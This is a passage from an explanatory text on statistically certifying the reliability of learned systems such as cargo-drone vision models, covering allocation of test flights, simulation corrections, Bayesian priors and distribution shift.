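Neyman allocation gives a slightly more precise estimate than equal numbers of flights in each condition if the profile is right, but a less precise one if fog is twice as common as the buyer thought. Unless the buyer is sure of the profile, equal numbers seem the better choice. Neyman allocation also requires failure rates that nobody knows before the test. The tester can estimate them from a small first round, but if no drone fails on a clear day in that round, the formula will assign no further flights to clear days, which cover most missions.

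If a crew flies 50 drones in one condition and none fails, the test shows about 94% reliability in that condition. A test of 29 flights in conditions drawn at random from the profile includes about three flights in fog on average, and has a 4.7% chance of including none. This random test can support the claim about all missions together, but a buyer who depends on deliveries in fog needs a separate requirement for fog.

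Fog also can't be scheduled, and a test range may close when it arrives. If all 73 fog flights take place on two mornings, their effective sample size is much smaller than 73. Simulation can add trials in scarce conditions, and *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) pairs many simulated trials with a few real ones.

### Thousands of small cells

Three kinds of weather are a crude description of what a camera records. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, apply the same weighted sum to tiny regions of the model's input. They want the probability that a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, gets the next random input wrong. Their worked example comes from a challenge set by Siemens, in which each input is a point in a square of side 1.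 The method has four steps:

1. *Divide the inputs into cells.* Dong and colleagues first estimate how far apart inputs with different correct labels lie. In the example this distance is about 0.0040, so they use cells 0.004 wide, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. Each cell should then have a single correct label.
2. *Weight the cells.* They place a small hump over every observed point and add up the humps, a technique called kernel density estimation. The height of the resulting surface at a cell's centre, times the cell's area, estimates the probability *w*ᵢ that the next input falls there.
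3. *Estimate each cell's failure probability.* They take the correct label from the data points in the cell, draw random inputs from the cell, and record the share *λ*ᵢ that the model gets wrong. If a cell has no data, they use the majority of the model's own answers as the correct label. If its data points have conflicting labels, they count the cell as always failing.
4. *Combine and bound.* The overall failure probability is the sum of *w*ᵢ*λ*ᵢ. Its variance is the sum of *λ*ᵢ²Var(*w*ᵢ) + *w*ᵢ²Var(*λ*ᵢ) + Var(*w*ᵢ)Var(*λ*ᵢ). The estimate plus 1.96 standard errors gives an upper bound at 97.5% confidence.

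Dong and colleagues ran this on the Siemens example and on two other artificial data sets of the same kind.

| Data set | Error on ordinary test points | Estimate from the cells | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

The bounds are extremely tight, yet the error on ordinary test points is much higher, by a factor of almost ten for the sparse data. If the test points come from the same profile, both columns estimate the same probability, so at least one of them is wrong. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to the model's robustness to small changes in its inputs. Another likely cause is the rule for empty cells, which uses the model's own answer as the correct label, so a model that is wrong throughout an empty cell still passes. The gap is smallest for the dense data,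 which fits this explanation.

Images need a further shortcut because a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, far too many to divide into cells. Dong and colleagues use a neural network to compress each image into a handful of numbers, estimate from these how common such images are, and test small regions around a random sample of real images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they estimated a failure probability of 31.5% for a normally trained model and 9.7% for one that had undergone *adversarial training*, meaning training on images altered to mislead it. On unaltered test photographs, the normally trained model did better, with an error rate of 8.5% against 16.3%. The cell method's estimates depend heavily on whether it is realistic to treat all images in a small region as equally likely, including pixel patterns that a camera would rarely produce.

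Dong and colleagues also tried the method on two vehicles, but they give the failure probabilities only in plots. A simulated underwater vehicle had to recognise six objects, such as a pipe and a docking cage. Adversarial training lowered its estimated failure probability, but its average precision on test images, a detection score with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. A real wheeled robot recognised five traffic signs. Adversarial training cut its average precision from 0.99 to 0.80, and to 0.52 for the one-way sign. Dong and colleagues conclude that losing too much accuracy may make the model less reliable overall.

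They assume that the data represent the operational profile, which is often untrue because developers deliberately collect balanced sets. They also assume that the model does better than random guessing in every cell and that the errors in the cell estimates are independent, though they call independence hard to justify. For images, they further assume that the choice of regions is the main source of uncertainty. The method covers only naming objects, not locating or tracking them. For the cargo drones, it could use stored images to show, at low cost, at which landing sites the model makes the most errors. It could not replace the flights, because one misread image need not end a mission and many missions fail for other reasons.

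### Random draws, designed experiments and the search for failures

Random draws from the profile produce common conditions often and rare ones seldom. An estimate of mission reliability needs this mix, but random sampling is a slow way to learn about rare conditions such as fog over snow. In a *designed experiment*, the tester chooses the conditions. Four factors (light, visibility, ground cover and wind) at three levels each give 81 combinations, and flying each combination four times takes 324 drones. Such a test can reveal interactions, for example that dusk and snow are harmless separately but cause many failures together. If the tester also has the profile, they can use the rates for the 81 combinations in the weighted sum.

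Real conditions have many more than four factors. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), testing many learned components comprehensively is no longer feasible, partly because small changes in the input can change a model's output. *Combinatorial coverage* is a less demanding goal, which requires only that every pair of levels from different factors occurs together at least once. For the four factors above, nine well-chosen flights achieve it. However, three of the nine would include dense fog, whatever its share of real missions, and 72 of the 81 full combinations would go untested. Zhao and colleagues point out that coverage measures which inputs testers have tried and does not provide an estimate of the remaining risk.

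In *adversarial search*, a person or an algorithm looks for conditions that make the model fail. If a search finds 40 failures in 50 flights, 80% is not an estimate of how often missions will fail, because the searcher chose those flights for their difficulty. The search also gives no useful upper limit on the failure rate, because the searcher may have missed other weaknesses.

Search results can be turned into a failure rate only if the tester knows the probability with which the search picked each condition. Each failure is then weighted by *p*/*q*, where *p* is the condition's probability in real use and *q* its probability in the search. Suppose fog makes up 10% of missions and the tester draws it 40% of the time. Of 100 flights, 40 are in fog and 16 of those fail, while two of the other 60 fail. The raw failure rate is 18%, but the weighted rate is (16 × 0.1/0.4 + 2 × 0.9/0.6)/100 =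 7%, the same as in the stratified example. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses this correction, the *Hansen–Hurwitz estimator*, for selection methods that favour likely failures. Methods that change their probabilities as results come in need a further adjustment, and no correction can account for conditions that the search had no chance of picking.

Searching for failures is better suited to repair, but even there it does not always beat random testing. Zhao and colleagues compare the two for a model with one flaw, which engineers fix completely if any test exposes it. For example, 100 test flights could be drawn at random from the profile or split equally among 20 scenarios. If missions over snow in fog make up 1% of all missions and the model fails in half of them, random testing misses the flaw 61% of the time and scenario testing only 3%. If the model instead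 fails in 2% of all missions, all of them in ordinary clear-day flying, which makes up 70% of missions, random testing misses the flaw 13% of the time and scenario testing 87%. Splitting tests equally among *n* scenarios is more likely to expose the flaw when the scenario containing it accounts for much less than 1/*n* of real use.

The number of flaws a search finds is a poor guide to how much fixing them improves the drone's reliability. Zhao and colleagues cite a study by E. Adams of large IBM programs, in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing a hundred such faults would improve reliability less than fixing one that causes a failure every foggy morning. Because every repair creates a new model version, a sensible maker searches and repairs first, freezes the model, and then draws fresh conditions at random for the demonstration.

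### Faults in the trials

People watching the same robot trial can disagree about whether it succeeded. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe how three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and put the cup down so that it tipped over. Two judged the trial a failure and one a success. The team recommends that the designer of the behaviour write detailed success criteria beforehand and that somebody else judge the trials. Success criteria also vary widely between papers. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 papers on learned robot hands and found that 98 state a success criterion, and no two criteria are the same. One requires the hand to hold an object for 20 seconds, another for half a second. Only 70 of the 113 papers state the number of trials.

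Conditions can also change without anyone noticing. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After somebody reorganised the laboratory, it failed all eight trials from the same starting positions. With a success rate of 65%, it would fail all eight in about one of every 4,400 such sets of trials. The researchers noticed the change only because they had recorded and reused the starting positions.

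Kress-Gazit and colleagues advise comparing policies in one session, in mixed order, without telling the evaluator which policy is running. Later studies have followed this advice, including *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025). In *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), the random order also spreads changes in lighting, wear and the operator's attention evenly over the policies. *Mulligan* (2026) gave the policies anonymous labels, reshuffled them for every starting position, and revealed which policy was which only after the session. A buyer who certifies a single model version has nothing to compare it with, but could mix in a few drones running an older version with a long record. If those do much worse than usual, something about the site has changed.

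Flights on the same day or route are not independent trials. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) makes the same point about factory robots, where each job starts from the state the last one left. It recommends treating the whole run as the statistical unit or modelling the dependence, and warns that corrections for dependence can be unreliable with few runs. *Beyond Binary Success* explains that testing every policy on the same fixed list of conditions makes comparisons fairer. However, the success rate on that list equals mission reliability only if the list has the same mix of conditions as real use.

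A model may do better in places that appeared in its training data. In *Mulligan*, the testers scored policies from 50 starting positions that they had never used to collect training data. A drone maker has to set aside whole routes rather than individual images, because consecutive frames from one flight are nearly identical. If customers will also fly some of the training routes, the test should include those routes in proportion to their share of missions.

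*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) warns that a developer who adjusts a system's settings to pass a zero-failure test can make it look more reliable than it is. This is like retesting repeatedly. If a maker puts 20 settings, each exactly 90% reliable, through separate 29-flight tests, the chance that at least one passes is about 62%. The buyer can guard against this by choosing the test conditions after the maker has frozen the model and its settings, and by keeping those conditions secret until the day of the test.

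Selective reruns do similar damage and are harder to spot. After a crash, the crew might remember a gust of wind, declare the flight invalid and launch another drone, but they don't look for gusts after a successful flight. In a test of 100 flights, a lot with five failures misses the 90% requirement and a lot with four meets it, so discarding one crash can change the result from fail to pass. Before the first launch, the crew should define what makes a flight invalid, and someone who doesn't know the outcome should apply that rule to every flight.

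## Can simulation or earlier evidence replace field trials?

A simulator can test the cargo drones' vision model on thousands of foggy evening flights overnight without using up any $5,000 drones. But the success rate in simulation may differ from the real one, and nobody knows beforehand by how much. Testers can still use simulation results if they either measure the error with a few real flights or state before the field trial how far they will trust the results.

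### Correcting a simulator with paired flights

Suppose a crew flies 100 drones in conditions drawn at random from the operational profile and records the wind, light and route of each flight. Engineers recreate every flight in the simulator, which gives 100 pairs of results. They then simulate another 10,000 flights in fresh conditions from the same profile. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the pairs to estimate the average error of the cheap predictions and subtract it from the large cheap average:

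estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *f*ⱼ − (1/*n*) Σ (*f*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ).

Here *f* is 1 if the simulated drone succeeds and 0 if it fails, and *y* is the same for the real drone. The left-hand sum covers the *N* flights that exist only in simulation, and the right-hand sum covers the *n* pairs. The 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(*s*²₍f−y₎/*n* + *s*²₍f₎/*N*),

where *s*²₍f−y₎ is the variance of the difference within pairs and *s*²₍f₎ is the variance of the simulated results. With thousands of simulated flights, *s*²₍f₎/*N* almost vanishes, so the width depends on how consistently the simulator matches reality, flight by flight.

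Suppose 92 of the 100 real flights succeed. The real flights alone give an estimated success rate of 92% ± 5.3 percentage points. The table compares two simulators, each with 93 successes in the paired flights and a 94% success rate in the other 10,000.

| | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Real and simulated drone both succeeded | 90 | 86 |
| Both failed | 5 | 1 |
| Only the real drone failed | 3 | 7 |
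| Only the simulated drone failed | 2 | 6 |
| Combined estimate | 93% ± 4.4 | 93% ± 7.1 |
| Real flights that would give the same width | about 146 | about 56 |

Both simulators have the same average error, one percentage point, and the correction removes it. But B mispredicts so many individual flights that using it is worse than ignoring it. As an approximation for pass/fail results, a simulator narrows this interval only if it mispredicts fewer flights than the drone fails. A program that predicted success for every flight would agree with 92 of the 100 real flights but would not narrow the interval. If the drone's reliability were 97%, the simulator would have to be wrong on fewer than about 3% of flights to help.

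In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela and colleagues tried the method on a robot arm. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, made a 3D model of each from one photograph, and recreated the robot, cameras and table in a simulator. They wanted to know how well a control policy trained on 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate handled other objects. They scored each attempt from 0 (no grasp) to 1 (complete success) and averaged the scores over five starting positions.

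With 60 objects tested both on hardware and in simulation, and 700 more in simulation only, the average 90% interval was 0.160 wide, compared with 0.187 for the 60 hardware tests alone. Adding the simulated tests reduced the hardware trials needed by over 25%. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. For a general-purpose policy called π₀, tested from four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%.

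Badithela and colleagues then left out the hardest of π₀'s four positions. The policy did well from the other three, and the simulator could not predict the small differences that remained. The correlation fell to about −0.05, and simulation brought no gain. This is a bad sign for the cargo drones, because a drone that nearly always succeeds also leaves little variation to predict.

Testers also cannot make up for a mediocre simulator by running it longer. When the team resampled its simulated objects up to 50,000 times, the interval stopped shrinking within about 5,000 resamples, and the 60 pairs determined its remaining width.

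A tester can limit the damage from a poor simulator by giving its results less weight. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, multiply the simulated results by a coefficient that depends on *ρ*, the correlation between simulated and real results. With the best coefficient, *n* pairs and *k* further simulated runs, the variance of the estimate is

(1/*n*) × (1 − *ρ*² × *k*/(*k* + *n*)) × Var(*y*).

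With many simulated runs, a correlation of 0.5 removes 25% of the variance and one of 0.9 removes 81%. Simulator A, with a correlation of 0.64, would remove about 41%, and B would have no effect. But the tester has to estimate the coefficient and the variance from the same few pairs. Badithela and colleagues object that the interval's coverage is not guaranteed in small samples, and in their own checks it seemed to fall as they added simulations.

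Pairing is also awkward for vehicles that don't come back. A drone that crashes into a lake may lose its flight log, and if the crew can recreate only the flights that left a log, the pairs will underrepresent failures. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) avoids pairing. It trains a neural network on simulations, results from other places and logs of older software to predict the outcome in given conditions, then corrects the network's average with real results held out of training. This reduced the variance by up to 38.4% in tests on driving and robot manipulation. The correction still needs real trials from the conditions of use.

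*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses simulators in a way that cannot invalidate the result. For each possible value of the reliability, the method starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against that value. Before each real trial, the simulators determine how much to bet, and only the real outcome changes the wealth. Once the wealth reaches 20, the tester rules that value out at 95% confidence. If the value were true, the bets would be fair, and the chance of the wealth ever reaching 20 would be at most one in 20.

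For pass/fail flights, the ideal bet is Wald's likelihood ratio. If a simulator predicts 97% reliability, the ideal bet against 90% multiplies the wealth by 0.97/0.90, or about 1.08, after each success and by 0.3 after each failure. Ruling out 90% reliability then takes 40 straight successes, and each failure adds about 16 to the number of successes needed. If the simulator wrongly predicts 99%, the bets are bolder, so a drone without failures passes after 32 flights, but each failure adds about 24 successes. In both cases, a drone that is really 90% reliable passes at most 5% of the time.

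Chen and Weng report that, across synthetic data and tests of three robots, their method's intervals were 52% narrower on average than those of nine other methods. They did not compare it with the paired method of Badithela and colleagues. The improvement shrank with fewer trials, to 32% with up to 30 trials and 10% with up to ten.

### Rare failures

Paired flights provide little information about injuries, because 100 flights will almost certainly include none. Plain simulation also needs many runs to measure rare events. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) explains that estimating a probability *p* to within a relative error *ε* takes about 1/(*pε*²) runs. One injury per 100,000 flight hours is one in 200,000 half-hour flights, so estimating that rate to within 10% takes about 20 million simulated flights. For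 a one-in-a-million event and 1% accuracy, *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) gives a figure of ten billion runs.

*Importance sampling* makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulator, then corrects for this with the same weights, *p*/*q*, that turned the results of a search for failures into a failure rate. Suppose a drone overshoots onto a road whenever the tailwind is at least four standard deviations above average. If wind follows a normal distribution, this happens on about 3.2 flights in 100,000. The tester can shift the distribution so that it is centred on four standard deviations above average. About half of the runs then end on the road, and each of those is weighted by e^(8−4*x*), where *x* is the tailwind in standard deviations above average. With 10,000 runs, the standard error is about 2% of the estimate. Plain simulation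 would need about 70 million runs for the same precision.

Now suppose that a strong headwind, at 3.6 standard deviations in the other direction, also drains the battery and brings the drone down on a road. The true probability is then about 19 in 100,000, six times as high. The tester who centred the runs on tailwinds will almost never draw such a headwind, and will still report 3.2 in 100,000 with an estimated error of 2%. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) proved in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that, in general for examples of this form, the estimate settles on the wrong value while the usual check, the spread of the results, shows no problem.

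In practice, testers don't know where the dangerous conditions are, so they use an algorithm to search for them. O'Kelly and colleagues simulated a whole self-driving system on a highway, with other cars that imitated recorded human drivers. Their algorithm, the *cross-entropy method*, runs a batch of simulations, picks out the most dangerous, shifts the sampling distribution towards them and repeats. It produced 2 to 20 times as many rare events as plain simulation. But such an algorithm can find one kind of failure and miss another. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) gives an example with three separate failure regions, where an adaptive method misses the third and produces a biased estimate.

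Simulating many ordinary flights as well is a simple safeguard. In the wind example, 10,000 plain runs would have an 85% chance of including at least one crash, most likely a headwind crash, which should make the tester suspicious. Arief and colleagues go further and train a classifier to draw a boundary around all the dangerous conditions, erring on the side of including too many, which gives an upper bound on the failure probability. The guarantee depends on the assumption that conditions more extreme than a dangerous one are also dangerous. That is plausible for wind but much less so for camera images, since a vision model may make more errors on a half-snowed field than on a fully white one. Images also have many dimensions, and according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), the variance of importance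 sampling grows roughly exponentially with the number of dimensions.

A failure that the simulator leaves out will not appear in simulation, however the samples are weighted. For example, if real lenses mist up when a drone descends from cold air but the simulator does not model misting, the simulated rate of that failure is zero. Pairing real flights with simulated ones would correct the error if misting were common. If it ruined one flight in 5,000, there would be a 98% chance that 100 pairs included no such failure.

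### Letting earlier data shorten the test

A *Bayesian* test, unlike a conventional one, uses what the buyer already knows about the lot's reliability. The buyer expresses that knowledge as a probability distribution over the possible reliabilities, called the *prior*, and updates it with each result. The updated distribution gives the probability that the lot is good enough, which a confidence level does not.

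Suppose the buyer initially treats all reliabilities between 0 and 100% as equally likely. The buyer then needs 28 straight successes, one fewer than the conventional 29, to be more than 95% sure that reliability is above 90%. Now suppose a previous lot of the same design completed 40 of 42 flights. If the buyer counts those as flights of the new lot, 18 straight successes are enough. Counting each old flight as half a flight raises that to 24. If the old lot had instead completed all 40 of its flights, a buyer who counted them fully would not need to test the new lot.

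*Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2023) applies this to whole fleets. It measures reliability by *disengagements*, occasions when the system detects a failure and the test driver has to take over. The prior is built from Waymo's reports to California's motor vehicle department for December 2017 to November 2019. A test plan specifies a number of vehicle-days and the maximum number of disengagements allowed.

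In their main example, a car drives about 210 miles a day. The buyer refuses to accept more than 0.016 disengagements per vehicle-day, or about one per 13,000 miles, and the producer considers 0.013 good enough. Zheng and colleagues searched for plans under which a fleet that passes has at most an 8.6% chance of being worse than the buyer's limit. Three of them are:

| Vehicle-days | Disengagements allowed | Chance of passing | Chance that a rejected fleet was good enough |
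|---|---|---|---|
| 687 | 10 | 64% | 18% |
| 965 | 15 | 71% | 14% |
| 1,302 | 21 | 76% | 10% |

These plans depend heavily on the prior. A fleet exactly at the buyer's limit would average about 21 disengagements in 1,302 vehicle-days, so it would pass the longest of the three tests about 57% of the time. The buyer's risk is only 8.6% because the prior, which is based on Waymo's record, makes such a bad fleet improbable. A conventional test that allows 21 disengagements would need about 1,800 vehicle-days to pass a fleet at the limit only 8.6% of the time.

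The shorter test is justified only if the new cars resemble the old ones. Zheng and colleagues also plan tests for fleets whose failure rate changes as engineers update the software, and those plans rely on the past trend as well. In their 2020 study of autonomous cars, Zhao and colleagues think extrapolating disengagement trends is useful for planning but not for making safety decisions.

### Assuming the worst prior

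A complete prior is a probability distribution over every possible failure rate, and nobody has evidence for much of it. An engineer may be able to defend "I am 90% confident that the car meets its design goal", but not the whole distribution. When a test has no failures, the conclusion can depend heavily on the unsupported parts.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only the part of the prior that the assessor can defend. Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor for a design goal *ε* for the failure rate and a probability *θ* that the car meets it. Infinitely many priors fit those two values. The method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim after the test, and the assessor reports that confidence.

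If the test has no failures, the worst prior has just two points. It places probability *θ* on the goal itself, the worst rate that still meets the goal. It places the remaining 1 − *θ* at the claimed limit *p*, because cars that barely miss the claim are the hardest to tell from good ones. After *n* miles without a failure, the confidence that the rate is below *p* is

*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

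Zhao and colleagues follow Kalra and Paddock in setting *p* to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and they set the goal *ε* 100 times lower. For 95% confidence, the number of miles required without a death is *n* ≈ ln[19(1 − *θ*)/*θ*] / (*p* − *ε*). With *θ* = 0.9, this is 0.747 / (1.08 × 10⁻⁸), or 69 million miles, compared with 275 million in the conventional calculation, which uses no prior belief. With *θ* = 0.1, it is 476 million miles. The other rows of the table come from the same formula.

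| Belief that the car meets the goal before testing | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who is 95% rather than 90% confident that the system is sound needs 69 million fewer test miles, but it is hard to imagine evidence that could distinguish those two levels of confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating this confidence, *θ*, from the share of similar systems that turned out to be sound after similar checks, with some caution about the data. They mainly mean this for the simple safety system that stops the car. Makers of cheap drones whose designs change every six months rarely have such a record of similar systems.

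After one death, the method needs 3.9 billion miles to support a claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles with *θ* = 0.9, compared with 243 million in the conventional calculation. The worst-case prior then treats every car that meets the design goal as almost perfect, so a single death is strong evidence that this car doesn't meet it. The method also never supports a claim of fewer deaths per mile than the design goal, however long the test, because the assessor stated no belief about lower rates.

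Assessors can also err by using the same worst-case prior for different questions. For example, the worst prior for the confidence that the rate is below a limit is not the worst for the expected number of deaths. Zhao and colleagues show that this mistake makes the results too optimistic.

For the cargo drones, suppose the buyer is 90% sure that they fail on at most 2% of missions. Nine straight successes then support 90% reliability, compared with 29 in a conventional test. A buyer who is only 50% sure needs 35. At best, the prior saves 20 drones worth $100,000, which is too little to justify a dispute over beliefs when the lot costs $50 million. The injury claim is a better reason to use a prior, but even a strong prior isn't enough. To support a limit of one injury per 100,000 flight hours, a buyer who is 90% sure that the true rate is at least 100 times lower would still need about 151,000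 flights without an injury, or 15 lots.

### Building up from component tests

Testing components on a bench uses up fewer drones than field trials. If a mission succeeds only when every component works, and components fail independently, the mission's reliability is the product of the component reliabilities. For example, if the airframe and motors together, the battery, and the camera are each 99% reliable, and the vision model is 98% reliable, the mission's reliability is 0.99³ × 0.98, or about 95%.

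If each of the four components passes 29 tests without a failure, the buyer has shown with 95% confidence that the product of their reliabilities is at least 90%. The probability that all the tests succeed is that product raised to the power 29, the same as for 29 tests of whole drones. The least-tested component limits the bound, so a thousand battery tests without a failure don't improve it if the vision model has been tested in only 29 independent sets of conditions, because all the remaining unreliability could be in the model.

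Multiplying component reliabilities gives the wrong answer when one component's performance depends on the state of another. Suppose the camera maker's specification allows slight blur, and 20% of the cameras in the lot have it. These cameras pass the bench test. The vision model's developers tested it on sharp images, where it succeeds on 98% of missions, but it succeeds on only 50% with blurred images. The model's real reliability is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.50, or 88%, and the drone's is about 86%. Multiplying the component test results overstates the drone's reliability by nine points, even though each result was correct.

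The correct product uses the model's reliability on the images that cameras from this lot produce. The buyer can estimate that by drawing cameras at random from the lot and running the model on their images, which costs little. Multiplying reliabilities measured separately can also understate the system's reliability. A camera that drops one frame in ten may fail its bench test even though the model steers well on the rest.

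Few public tests measure this effect on cheap drones. *Pairing Bayesian Methods and Systems Theory to Enable Test and Evaluation* (Wach, Krometis and colleagues, 2022) describes running the same image-recognition model on two drones, a Ryze Tello with a 5-megapixel camera and a Parrot ANAFI with a 21-megapixel one. The drones were set up side by side to detect cars on the same street, and their images differed visibly. The paper treats the cheap drone as a prototype and proposes a network of conditional probabilities for applying its results to the better drone and then to the real mission. It reports no detection rates, and its data set was small. A drone maker under price pressure would do the reverse, using a good camera in development and a cheaper one in production. Success with the good camera would then be much weaker evidence about the cheaper one.

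O'Kelly and colleagues consider separate component tests insufficient for a self-driving car, because flaws in complex systems often arise where components meet, so they simulate the whole vehicle. But such a simulation reproduces the blur problem only if somebody has measured the production cameras' blur and put it into the simulator.

### Unaffordable trials or untested assumptions

Defenders of simulation and earlier evidence argue that without them, assessors usually have only a small field test, such as the 20 to 30 runs common in robotics. O'Kelly and colleagues add that testing cars on public roads puts bystanders at risk, which is also true of testing drones over houses. Since engineers cannot yet prove that a learned system's design is correct, an assessor who discards earlier evidence has little else to rely on.

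Critics reply that the answer then depends on the simulator or the prior, and that the maker usually supplies both. In the robot-arm study, for example, Badithela and colleagues adjusted the simulated lighting until the policy performed as well as possible. This was harmless in their design because the paired real trials corrected any overestimate. If a drone maker did the same and reported only the simulated success rate, that rate would be inflated.

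The objection is therefore strong against some of these methods and weak against others. With paired flights or Chen and Weng's bets, a bad simulator means the buyer needs more flights, but it doesn't make a false claim more likely, provided that the real flights are a fair sample of use. Claims about injuries lack this protection because nobody can fly enough to expose an error in the simulator or the prior. Littlewood and Strigini's argument about ultra-reliable software, that most of the confidence has to exist before the test, applies to these claims almost unchanged.

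A buyer can test the maker's simulator at low cost. The maker gives the buyer a frozen copy before the test flights, and the buyer runs it on the conditions recorded in each flight and counts how often its predictions differ from what happened. For the injury claim, the buyer can ask for the result under several values of *θ* and the evidence for each value.

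## Does the claim still hold when conditions differ from the test?

If the cargo drones pass their test in a mild autumn and then fly through the winter, the certified 90% may no longer hold. Certification methods usually assume that there is no *distribution shift*, which is a difference between the conditions of the test and the conditions of use. For aircraft that land by camera, *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) proposes that the applicant list every condition in which the model will operate, with its expected share, and draw the test data from the same distribution. The resulting claim depends on the list being complete and the shares being accurate.

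Use can depart from the list in three ways:

1. *New proportions*: the drones meet the conditions that the crew tested, but in a different mix, such as fog on 40% of missions instead of 10%.
2. *New conditions*: the drones meet something that the test left out, such as ice on the lens.
3. *Changed outcomes*: the conditions on the list look the same as before, but the drones succeed less often in them, for instance because an opponent has learned to mislead them.

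Which of these applies depends partly on how the tester describes the conditions. If the description includes the strength of jamming, a stronger jammer is a new condition. If it covers only weather and light, the same jammer makes flights on clear days fail more often, and nothing in the description explains why.

### New proportions

When only the mix changes, the old flights are still good evidence. The tester can recalculate the total with the same kind of weight that corrects a search for failures, here the condition's share in use divided by its share in the test (*w*). Suppose a crew flew 100 drones and a new customer's route has much more fog:

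| Condition | Flights | Failures | Share of the test | Share on the new route | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90 | 3 | 90% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Fog | 10 | 2 | 10% | 40% | 4 |

The measured failure rate was 5%. On the new route it is (3 × 0.67 + 2 × 4) / 100, or 10%. The new estimate is also less certain, because ten foggy flights now determine most of it. A common formula for the effective sample size is

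*n*ₑ = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*².

Here Σ*w* is 100 and Σ*w*² is 200, so the 100 flights provide about as much evidence as 100²/200 = 50 flights on the new route. If the new route had fog every day, they would provide only as much as ten.

The formula is only a rule of thumb, because it depends only on the weights, not on the results. In this example it overstates the effective number of flights, because outcomes in fog are harder to predict than outcomes on clear days. The standard error of the 10% estimate is about 5.2 percentage points, the same as 33 independent flights would give.

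Reweighting works only if the drones are as reliable in each condition as they were in the test. It also needs some test flights in every condition, because calculating the weight for an untested condition would require dividing by zero.

### New conditions

A tester who knows nothing about a new condition can assume that every mission in it fails. If the failure rate is at most *f* in the tested conditions, and a share *δ* of missions takes place in untested ones, then the overall failure rate is at most

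(1 − *δ*)*f* + *δ*.

Suppose the drones fail on 2% of missions in tested conditions, and 10% of missions take place in untested ones. If every mission in untested conditions failed, the overall failure rate would be 0.9 × 2% + 10% = 11.8%, so the buyer can no longer claim 90% reliability. With a 2% failure rate in tested conditions, the claim holds only if untested conditions make up no more than about 8% of missions. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate in tested conditions is at most 2% takes 149 flights without a failure.

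Assuming total failure can be reasonable, because learned components sometimes do fail completely. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) measured how a learned policy for household robots coped with blurred images. The policy's average success rate was 73.8% with sharp images, and fell to 55.0%, 22.5% and 0% at three increasing levels of blur. Changes in lighting had almost no effect on the average, because improvements on some tasks offset declines on others. A drone buyer who looks only at the average could therefore miss a route on which new lighting makes the drones much less reliable.

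A few flights in the new condition can lower the bound a lot. If 29 drones all succeed there, the failure rate in that condition is at most 10% at 95% confidence, and the overall bound falls from 11.8% to 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%. Because the calculation combines two bounds at 95% confidence, the result holds with at least 90% confidence.

When many new conditions are tested, some tests will pass by luck. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying learned control policies in simulation, therefore makes each bound stricter when it tests several conditions. In one experiment, it simulated each policy 10,000 times under each of nine combinations of mass and friction. One policy for a simulated car failed in 19.3% of runs when mass and friction were both 25% below normal. The upper bound on its failure rate was 20.3%, above the 5% limit. If the buyer of the cargo drones applied the same correction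 to nine conditions, each condition would require 50 straight successes instead of 29, for a total of 450 drones worth $2.25 million.

A more general bound uses the *total variation distance* between test and use. If *pₖ* is the share of condition *k* in the test and *qₖ* its share in use, the distance is

*d* = ½ Σ |*pₖ* − *qₖ*|.

The distance *d* between the mix of conditions in the test and the mix in use is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If the outcomes within each condition stay the same, the failure rate in use is at most the failure rate in the test plus *d*. In the example with 10% untested missions, *d* is 0.1 and the bound is 12%, slightly looser than 11.8%. For the route where fog rises from 10% to 40% of missions, *d* is 0.3 and the bound is 35%, while reweighting gave an estimate of 10%. The distance is useful when the tester knows roughly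 how much the mix has changed but not which conditions changed.

For camera images, the distance can be useless. Suppose every camera in a new batch has a dead pixel in the corner. That pixel perfectly distinguishes the new images from the old ones, so the distance is 1 and the bound allows every mission to fail, even if the vision model ignores that corner.

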